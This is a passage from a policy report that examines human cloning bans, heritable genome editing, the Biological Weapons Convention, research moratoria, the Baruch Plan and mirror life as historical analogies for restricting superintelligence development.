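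The 34 countries that voted against the declaration were not voting to allow reproductive cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, France and India all said they opposed it. Spain, which had sponsored the total ban in 2003, had come to favour therapeutic cloning and also voted no. Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted no because the declaration lacked consensus. Britain's delegate blamed the failure to agree a treaty on the "intransigence" of states that would not let others permit research, while Costa Rica's blamed a small group that had rejected any mention of human life. The Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reported that the Bush administration claimed the result as a victory. Countries that allowed therapeutic cloning said they would carry on as before.

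Every government opposed cloning people, but they never adopted a global treaty against it because they disagreed about research that shares its first four steps. A treaty on superintelligence could run into the same trouble if it also restricted the work leading up to superintelligence. Still, no human clone has been confirmed in more than twenty years without a treaty, so a global treaty is not what has held human cloning back.

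### What national laws forbid

Many countries independently made reproductive cloning a crime. Germany did so before Dolly, in its Embryo Protection Act of 1990, which also covers therapeutic cloning and allows up to five years in prison. Japan passed a law in 2000 with a maximum sentence of ten years. France created a category of "crimes against the human species" in 2004 and set the maximum sentence for reproductive cloning at thirty years. Canada's delegate told the UN General Assembly in 2005 that all forms of reproductive cloning were illegal in Canada.

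A legislature can forbid the birth of cloned children and still permit research, as Britain's did in 2001. That November a High Court judge ruled that the existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones, so no law clearly prohibited cloning a child. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Scientists could still clone embryos for research under licence.

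No US federal law makes reproductive cloning a crime. The House passed bans on all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. Senators who wanted to protect therapeutic cloning would not vote for a total ban, and their opponents would not accept a narrower one, so Congress deadlocked, as the UN did. Some states, including California and Michigan, have their own bans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asserted since 1998 that anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. Lawyers have questioned whether it has that power.

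The United States has many fertility clinics and wealthy customers, and many states have no criminal statute that specifically forbids reproductive cloning. Still, no American clinic has produced a clone. Fear of prison can therefore explain only part of the restraint, though a clinic would also risk lawsuits, the loss of its doctors' licences and a fight with the FDA.

### Heritable genome editing

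Heritable genome editing (the germline engineering on Aguirre's list) alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm. Critics fear, as they do with cloning, that children will be injured and that the practice will lead to made-to-order children. But it offers parents more than cloning does, because it might spare their children a serious inherited disease. It therefore tests how well a similar norm holds when people have more reason to break it.

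The norm did not stop the first attempt. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, but none had raised a public alarm. After the announcement, researchers around the world condemned him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. China amended its criminal code, and since 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can face up to seven years in prison.

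Scientists also tried to strengthen the norm. In March 2019 eighteen researchers and ethicists, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in Nature for a global moratorium on heritable editing. Under their plan, countries would allow none for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that a country could permit a particular use, but only if it gave public notice, assessed the case openly and found broad support at home. In May 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year halt to heritable editing. Neither call was binding, and the second suggests that the organisations thought the existing restraint was weakening.

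One reason is that the technique has improved. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, which in human embryos can cause large unintended changes, including the loss of a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies that used it on human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that six years earlier she had considered embryo editing a "non-starter" and that the new work made therapeutic use conceivable again. Significant obstacles remain, and laws in 70 countries still bar heritable editing.

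Investors have also become interested. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* named three start-ups that had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. The article also described a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025, where some participants wanted to engineer smarter and stronger children as well as healthier ones.

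A reporter who visited Origin's laboratory for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) found the work at an early stage. The company extracts stem cells from donated embryos and tests its gene editors on them. Tie says she will not proceed until the method is safe. She hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban on the FDA considering experiments with edited embryos. Congress first put that ban into a spending law in 2015 and has to renew it each year, so it would lapse if legislators left it out of a year's spending law.

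Nicole and Asaf Ezra, a couple who donated embryos to Origin, have also invested in it. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. They have gone through several rounds of IVF to find an embryo without the mutation. They found one, but the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. Screening embryos can in principle solve their problem without editing, but it has not yet led to a child.

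Even people who might accept embryo editing in rare cases are uneasy about the companies. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, told NPR that a hasty mistake could set back the whole field. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, fears that clinics will open in countries with looser rules and attract patients from elsewhere. As of October 2026, there is no confirmed report of an edited baby since He's experiment.

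### Why nobody has cloned a person

Ord attributes the restraint on human cloning to a moral change in which researchers stopped wanting to clone people. He thinks analysts underrate such changes because they assume people always follow narrow self-interest. He compares this case to women's suffrage in England. A forecaster who modelled male voters as purely selfish would have predicted that they would never share power. They did share it, and Ord thinks an important part of the reason was that they came to believe it was right.

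The lack of a treaty and the gaps in American law support Ord to a degree, as do some scientists' statements. BioEdge reported that Mu-ming Poo, who co-wrote the 2018 macaque study, said no barrier to cloning primates remained but that his team had no intention of cloning humans and "society will not permit" it. The team's lack of desire is what Ord would expect, but the belief that others would intervene would restrain even a scientist who did want to clone someone.

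Ord's history fits eugenics better than cloning. Many intellectuals wanted eugenics, and American states, Sweden and Nazi Germany practised it by forcibly sterilising people. Opinion turned against it largely after people saw what the Nazis did with it. Human cloning never had that kind of support. Politicians and scientists condemned it within days of the news about Dolly, when nobody was close to cloning a person. Most researchers therefore had no ambition to give up, and a norm against something few people want does not have to be very strong.

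Scientists also still wanted to clone human embryos for research, and where the law allowed it, some worked for years to obtain stem cells that way. Interest fell mainly after 2007, when researchers learned to turn ordinary adult cells into similar stem cells without using an embryo. A convenient substitute therefore explains much of the restraint in research cloning that Ord attributes to conscience.

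Weak demand may explain much of the restraint on reproductive cloning too. Infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and most people who miss a dead relative understand that a clone would be a different person. There has always been some demand (Antinori and Zavos said that couples had volunteered), but never enough to attract serious investment.

The physical danger of human cloning discourages even people who see nothing wrong with cloning in itself. A doctor who attempted it would expect many miscarriages, probably some dying or disabled newborns, and serious risks to the surrogate mothers. The danger also makes the moral norm against cloning easier to maintain, because people who disagree about human dignity can still agree that such an experiment would be cruel. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from the norm and how much from the danger.

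A would-be cloner also needs help from many people, any of whom could report the project and most of whom hold licences they could lose. The team that cloned macaques in 2018 used more than 400 eggs. Obtaining hundreds of human eggs means finding many donors and giving them hormones and minor surgery, and the cloner would then need embryologists and a clinic willing to transfer the embryos. This protection is limited, since He Jiankui found both patients and medical staff for his project, and people who knew about it kept quiet.

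Finally, a successful cloner would leave lasting evidence, because a DNA test on the donor and the child could expose the crime decades later. A cloner who wanted fame would have to invite such a test. This deterrent works only if someone has a reason to test the child, so a secret clone might escape notice.

The record since 1997 cannot show how much each of these causes contributed, because all of them have been present the whole time. Clonaid and the fertility doctors openly rejected the norm, so their apparent failure suggests that difficulty and lack of access were enough to stop them. But their failure cannot show what would have stopped the far more capable researchers who never tried.

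Advances in technology could help show which cause has mattered most. Suppose biologists learned to clone monkeys about as safely as clinics now carry out IVF. If danger had been the main restraint on human cloning, some clinic in a permissive country would probably offer it within a few years. Clinics would advertise but find few customers if the main restraint had been lack of demand. The strongest support for Ord's account would be competent doctors still refusing willing customers, even where cloning was legal. Researchers could get weaker evidence sooner by asking embryologists whether they would clone a person if it were safe, legal and well paid, though their answers may differ from what they would do.

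Embryo editing will probably be the first real test of the norm, because its safety is improving and families such as the Ezras want it. Some founders and investors are already preparing for it, so the norm no longer restrains everyone with money and skill. They say they are waiting for proof of safety and a change in the law. If most doctors joined them once they had both, that would show the norm was largely a judgement about risk, which better technique can overturn. Ord's argument depends on many doctors still refusing even then.

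## What the Biological Weapons Convention achieved and where it failed

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. By contrast, nobody has cloned a person, even though governments could not agree on a treaty against human cloning.

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapon. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons. Many states joined the protocol while reserving a right to retaliate in kind, which gave them a reason to keep stocks. The convention had 189 parties in March 2026, according to Wikipedia's article *Biological Weapons Convention*. The eight states outside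 it were Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Israel, Somalia and Syria.

### What the treaty requires

Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins (poisons made by living things) of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same promise covers weapons and equipment designed to use these agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

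Article I does not list forbidden germs, but makes the legality of a stock depend on its purpose, with the type and quantity as evidence. A laboratory may grow a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but it could not justify several tonnes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It still worked after biologists started to splice genes in 1973, because Article I already covered any engineered virus made as a weapon. A list written in 1972 would soon have been out of date.

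A purpose-based definition is weak because outsiders have to judge intentions. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, filled with harmless material, to learn how well it spread its contents. The US government regarded the work as defensive, but some officials doubted that the treaty allowed anyone to build such a device. If another country had secretly done the same, Washington would probably have suspected an offensive programme.

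Article II gave the original parties nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. American agencies certified that they had complied as of 26 December 1975, the last day allowed. The treaty did not require anyone to witness the destruction.

Article III forbids parties to transfer biological weapons to anyone or to help anyone make them. This can conflict with Article X, which entitles parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. When an exporting country cites Article III to refuse the sale of a fermenter, the importing country can cite Article X to complain.

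Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its own territory. National governments decide how and when to do this, and their choices have varied widely. Britain passed a Biological Weapons Act in 1974, before the treaty took effect, while the United States had no equivalent criminal law until 1990.

A party to the convention that suspects a breach can consult the others under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The council may then investigate, and parties must cooperate. But any of the council's five permanent members, which include Russia, China and the United States, can veto an investigation. No party used Article VI until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France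 voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

The Biological Weapons Convention has unlimited duration under Article XIII and sets no conditions for lifting its ban, so the ban is permanent in the sense used here. A party may withdraw on the same grounds as under MIRI's draft treaty, but with three months' notice instead of twelve, and it must state the extraordinary events that led it to leave. No party has ever withdrawn, but a government willing to cheat has little reason to withdraw, since leaving would reveal its plans.

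### Why states accepted it

Until the late 1960s, diplomats usually discussed biological and chemical weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons first, because governments seemed readier to give those up. The Soviet Union resisted splitting the two until 1971. By then the United States had renounced biological weapons on its own.

Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of the American programmes in spring 1969, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection of declassified papers. It was the first in over fifteen years. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced the result and warned that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970.

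Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. He promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones, so its armed forces could keep their chemical stockpile. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded the decision, abolished the official term "chemical and biological warfare" so that officials would discuss the two separately.

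Biological weapons were poorly suited to military use. Infected soldiers can keep fighting for days before they fall ill. Sunlight kills many germs, a change of wind can blow them back over the side that released them, and a contagious disease may spread to allies. The United States also did not need germs to deter a germ attack, because it had nuclear weapons. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, recalled Nixon saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

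American research also risked showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, a danger Bill Joy later stressed. And Nixon wanted a gesture of goodwill while protesters were criticizing him for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

The weapons had not failed when Nixon renounced them. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the American programme, describes the programme as having just "reached fruition" after 25 years. During the 1960s the armed forces had run trials in the Pacific in which aircraft released germs upwind of barges carrying caged monkeys. The results suggested that a single aircraft could infect people over a very large area. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep an offensive capability, but Nixon overruled them. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile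 over the next three years.

The United States had already decided to give up biological weapons whatever other countries did, which helps explain why it would sign a treaty without inspections. The treaty required it to give up almost nothing more and might restrain other countries. American leaders thought they could rely on nuclear retaliation if another country cheated. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1971, and the US Senate approved the final text unanimously in December 1974.

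### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, which had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s, enlarged its programme after signing the treaty. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, had helped persuade the leadership that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapon possible, and military money would also help Soviet biology catch up with the West. In 1973 and 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but developed weapons alongside the military's own laboratories.

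Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet biological weapons programme comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who moved to the United States in 1992. He put the programme's total workforce at about 60,000, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. He described a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax powder within a year of an order to mobilise. Soviet scientists also worked on antibiotic-resistant plague and on smallpox, which doctors were then eradicating. Other experts doubt some of Alibek's more dramatic claims about engineered viruses but agree that the programme was enormous.

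The clearest sign of this failure came from an accident in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, where people in the southern part of the city began to die of anthrax in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. In March 1980 the United States publicly asked whether germs had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. The Soviet Union denied it, and outsiders had no right to investigate on site. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, found the meat story plausible for much of the 1980s.

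Meselson was able to investigate only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. He and his colleagues published the results in Science in 1994, as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Their reasoning ran as follows:

1. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, and asked survivors and relatives where each had lived and worked.
2. They plotted these places on a map. Most patients had spent their days or nights in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the military compound to the city's southern edge.
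3. They found that sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to about fifty kilometres away.
4. They checked the weather records. The wind had blown along that line on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever shops had sold it, so the cases would probably not have fallen in a straight line downwind of a military laboratory. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had also hidden autopsy notes and tissue samples, which showed chest damage typical of inhaled anthrax. The researchers concluded that spores had escaped into the air from the compound. They estimated that the release, which killed at least 66 people, amounted to between a few milligrams and almost a gram of powder.

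Their study established how the spores had spread, but a defector exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. The British and American governments then pressed Moscow in private. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and that the offensive programme had continued in breach of the treaty. That September Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its biological sites. The visits stopped within a few years because the governments could not agree on access, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

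The Soviet deception lasted twenty years, from signature to admission. Western governments suspected it for at least twelve of those years but never filed a complaint under Article VI, because the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation.

### Iraq

Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War, so it had weaker legal duties during the 1980s than the Soviet Union did. In those years it produced thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin and loaded biological agents into about 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs.

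After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council sent inspectors to Iraq with far greater powers than any treaty has given its own staff. They could go almost anywhere and demand almost any document. Even so, Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until the summer of 1995, and it passed off its main factory, Al Hakam, as an animal feed plant. Trade records helped expose the programme by showing that Iraq had imported, in a single year, about 39 tonnes of the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. The inspectors eventually succeeded, but only in a defeated country that was under sanctions and could not refuse them entry.

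### Why there are no inspectors

Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium or plutonium, which few civilian activities need and which are slow and expensive to make. Biological weapons inspectors have no comparably distinctive material to look for, because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine one month and for a weapon the next. Staff who expect an inspection can sterilise the equipment beforehand, and a few frozen vials are enough to start a new stockpile within weeks. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports a growing view among specialists that true verification may be impossible for this reason.

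In 1995 governments began to negotiate a protocol that would have given the treaty an inspectorate. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, admitted visitors to some of them, and accepted an investigation if another party suspected a breach. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, which by then ran to about 200 pages. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. At the review conference that December the United States proposed ending the negotiations, and delegates adjourned the conference for a year.

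The protocol's supporters, who included most European governments, thought that declarations and visits would make cheating slower, more expensive and riskier, even though inspectors would not find every hidden laboratory. The Americans feared that a clean report from a weak inspectorate would create false confidence in a country that was cheating. Nobody has tested either view, because nobody has ever run such a system in ordinary peacetime. The Soviet case gives some support to both. Visitors might have spotted that Biopreparat's factories were far too large for their stated purpose, but the Soviet government was practised at disguising them.

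Instead, the treaty has an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which states created in 2006 with three staff and which remains about that size. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects under the equivalent chemical treaty, employs around 500 people. Toby Ord pointed out in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that the biological treaty ran on less money than an average McDonald's restaurant. Parties are supposed to send yearly reports about their laboratories and vaccine plants, but for many years fewer than half did so, and the unit has no authority to check the reports.

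### The negotiations of 2025 and 2026

The parties hold a review conference about every five years. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, which put verification back on the agenda after two decades. The group covers seven subjects, including compliance, scientific developments and aid to poorer members. It must adopt its report by consensus (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025), so any one of the 189 parties can block it.

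The United States seemed to change its position in September 2025. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. But the administration never explained what the system would examine or how. It sent no working paper to the meetings in Geneva that December, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a specialist who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years.

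American officials held a lunchtime event on 15 December. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested using AI to help states fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He added that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures" but did not explain how, and he did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end. AI could plausibly help with such tasks, because a program can compare trade records, publications and job advertisements faster than a few officials in Geneva can. But it needs data, which a government that refuses to admit inspectors can also withhold. Fluegel found that even enthusiasts did not expect AI to close the verification gap alone. He valued the speech mainly as a sign of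 interest from a president who might be persuaded to do more.

Most delegates wanted to finish the working group's report in 2025, fifty years after the treaty took effect. They missed that date, and CBW Events (2026), a service that reports on the negotiations, described their frustration. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of the parties, which lasted one day instead of three. The working group met again in February and August 2026.

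Delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft by the end of the August session, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The report may be further from completion than that figure suggests. Agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and on the first day several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in private. The chair had also set aside the hardest subjects: how far the new bodies should need consensus, what powers the annual meeting should have, and whether states may challenge restrictions on trade in biological equipment. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, also found the parties deeply divided over that trade.

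The parties have five days left to negotiate, from 7 to 11 December 2026. They will hold their annual meeting the following week and choose dates for the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process risked "imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, heard some delegates wonder whether a different forum would work better, and he suggested the Geneva Protocol.

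Even if states adopted the draft, the treaty would still have no inspectors. The draft would create a body to advise on science, another to promote cooperation, and a further working group to discuss compliance and verification. That group could consider legally binding measures, but in August 2026 the United States was again questioning the words "legally binding".

### What the treaty changed

The convention helped change declared policy on biological weapons. In the 1960s the United States openly maintained a biological arsenal, whereas today no government claims to have one or asserts a right to one. The treaty was not the only cause, because Nixon renounced the weapons more than two years before anyone signed it, and Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s. But it made such decisions harder to reverse. A later president could otherwise have restarted the American programme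 with a secret order, but under the treaty he would have had to break the law or withdraw publicly and give reasons.

The convention did much less to change what governments did in secret. The Soviet Union expanded its programme, and in 1989 the director of the CIA told Congress that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons. Nixon's decision to renounce them may even have encouraged the Soviet effort, and Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* examines its unintended consequences. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI made this distrust worse by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme. Without inspections, the United States had no convincing way to prove that it had disarmed.

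More recent accusations are fewer but hard to assess. In *Remarks to the 2021 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2021), the United States asserted that some states still had "sophisticated, well-established" programmes. In its published assessments, it accuses Russia and North Korea but is more guarded about China. The Washington Times (2025) quoted an American official's concern about Chinese research on toxins "with potential dual-use applications", but much ordinary medical research also fits that description. American intelligence agencies have been wrong before, as in 2002, when they concluded that Iraq had revived its biological programme.

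CBW Events credits the treaty with a "major part" in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, as many people had feared they would. This is plausible, since the treaty gives suppliers a reason to refuse suspicious orders and gives a government's own lawyers and scientists grounds to object. But most countries may never have wanted the weapons, and nobody knows how many would have built them without the treaty.

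The norm against biological weapons is stronger than the record of compliance suggests. The Soviet government lied about Sverdlovsk rather than defend its programme, and when Russia went to the Security Council in 2022, it presented itself as the treaty's defender. Concealment also makes the weapons less useful militarily, because a country cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having, and its troops cannot openly train to use it.

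Still, shame led the Soviet leadership to hide the work rather than stop it, and it did not deter most of the people involved. Ord attributes the restraint on human cloning to researchers' consciences, but thousands of Soviet scientists, some of them physicians, developed plague and smallpox as weapons for well over a decade before Pasechnik defected. The state had told many of them that the Americans were doing the same, and it punished disclosure severely. A norm among scientists may work only in a society where they can learn the truth and refuse to take part.

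### Did states give up anything they valued?

Sceptics can argue that the treaty succeeded only with governments that had little use for biological weapons. The nuclear powers had better weapons. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, and Nixon was taped in the White House calling the treaty "silly" on 11 April 1972, the day after it was signed. Armies valued chemical weapons more, so governments left them out of the 1972 treaty, took another twenty years to agree a ban, and then insisted on inspections. Governments accepted a ban without inspections only on weapons they thought they could tolerate others keeping. The Soviet and Iraqi governments, the two known to have wanted biological weapons most, went on making them.

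The American decision only partly fits this account. The programme worked, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep it. Nixon's advisers placed less value than the generals did on an American monopoly, which could not last because the same research would eventually have armed weaker countries. A government can give up a useful weapon because it would rather nobody had one. That motive is still self-interested, but it could apply to powerful weapons as well as poor ones.

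Having nuclear weapons as a substitute also explains the behaviour of fewer than ten states. For the rest, biological weapons might have been the cheapest deterrent available. Many of those countries face no serious enemy or are protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, so their restraint proves little. Ukraine is harder for a sceptic to explain. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, has capable biologists, and has been fighting for its survival since 2022. Russia has repeatedly accused it of developing biological weapons, but the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council in March 2022 that she knew of no such programme, and no credible evidence of one has appeared since. Ukraine has a selfish reason to abstain, because it depends on Western arms and would probably lose them if it built a biological weapon. But Western governments would cut it off largely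 because they consider such weapons unacceptable, so the norm can restrain even a government that cares only about its own survival, as long as it needs help from others who take the norm seriously.

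## Which conditions made restraint possible, and whether AI meets them

The records of human cloning and biological weapons suggest that the legal form of a ban explains little by itself. Seven features of the two cases seem to explain more:

- a small benefit forgone: few people wanted a clone, and the United States could rely on nuclear weapons instead of germs
- few capable actors: the fewer people or states that can build something, the fewer have to agree not to
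- visible violations: a DNA test can expose a clone decades later, whereas a vaccine plant can hide a weapons programme
- available substitutes: infertile couples could turn to IVF
- early timing: politicians condemned human cloning before anyone had built a company or a career on it
- a clear line: British law forbids placing a cloned embryo in a woman, which is a single, recognisable act
- moral revulsion: people who find a technology abhorrent may refuse to work on it even where nobody inspects them

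Anyone can fit seven conditions to two cases, so the list needs testing on others.

### Two halts in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second inserted DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, into bacteria. They wanted the halt to last until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The halt is usually called a moratorium, but in this report's terms it was a voluntary conditional prohibition.

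The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the risk. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria.

Researchers stopped some recombinant DNA experiments even though the work promised large benefits. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, scientists could easily recognise the kinds Berg had named, and no industry stood to lose money. These conditions were enough for a short halt, but many researchers would probably have refused if Berg had asked them to give up the work for good.

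Gain-of-function research alters a germ in ways that can make it more dangerous, often to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause interrupted 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) exempted 10 of them before lifting the pause in December 2017, once the government had a procedure for reviewing proposals. Scientists disagreed about how useful the research was. They also had trouble defining which experiments it included, because nobody can be sure what an altered virus will do until someone has made it.

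The U.S. government has since gone further. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as helping a germ to spread or evade a vaccine, if the consequences for society could be serious. The policy replaces four earlier frameworks, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, and NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition. The ban does not cover privately funded work, and according to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would take new legislation. The government could act without Congress because it pays for much of this research. It lacks that leverage over frontier AI, which companies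 mostly fund themselves.

### The Baruch Plan

The failure to control nuclear weapons is a harder test, because these weapons promised a decisive advantage. In March 1946 a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed a UN agency that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They thought inspections alone would not be enough (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

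Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal in June, made it tougher. He wanted to abolish the veto on atomic matters, begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and have the United States give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining assets were its secrecy about its progress and its secrecy about its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to proceed. The Soviet Union responded with a plan that kept the veto and required the destruction within three months of all atomic bombs, which only the United States had. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan by 10 votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

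Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. Stalin committed to building a bomb after August 1945. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and to give them leverage in diplomacy. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union. States later settled for less, and *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a much weaker body that oversaw partial measures.

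In 1946 only one state had the bomb, and everyone knew what it had done to two cities. Few actors were capable and the danger was obvious, but the American and Soviet governments did not reach an agreement because each expected to be safer with the weapon than without it. The case also suggests an eighth condition, a way to disarm in stages that leaves neither side exposed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the two powers would have found a symmetrical bargain more easily if they had been equally strong. American and Chinese AI developers are closer to equal than the superpowers were in 1946, which may help.

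Supporters of an AI moratorium can take some encouragement from the plan's early success. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States had made it official policy to put the most powerful weapon in history under an international agency. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to the shock of the bomb and partly to the war, which had made people doubt ordinary politics. AI has so far produced no comparable shock.

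### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of their key sugars are right-handed. Mirror life would be an organism with all of this reversed. It does not exist, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., RAND, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years.

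In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal Science against ever making a mirror bacterium. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by academics at the National University of Singapore, explains their reasoning. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to a bacterium whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it either. If it survived despite finding less to eat, it could infect people, animals and plants, though nobody can confirm this without making one.

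Several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves but changed their minds after studying the risk. Ord believes the same kind of change happened with cloning. But the mirror-life scientists had little to lose by giving up their goal. *Risky Business*, from NTI, cites mirror life's lack of practical benefit as a reason to govern it early, and *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes the field as small and poorly funded.

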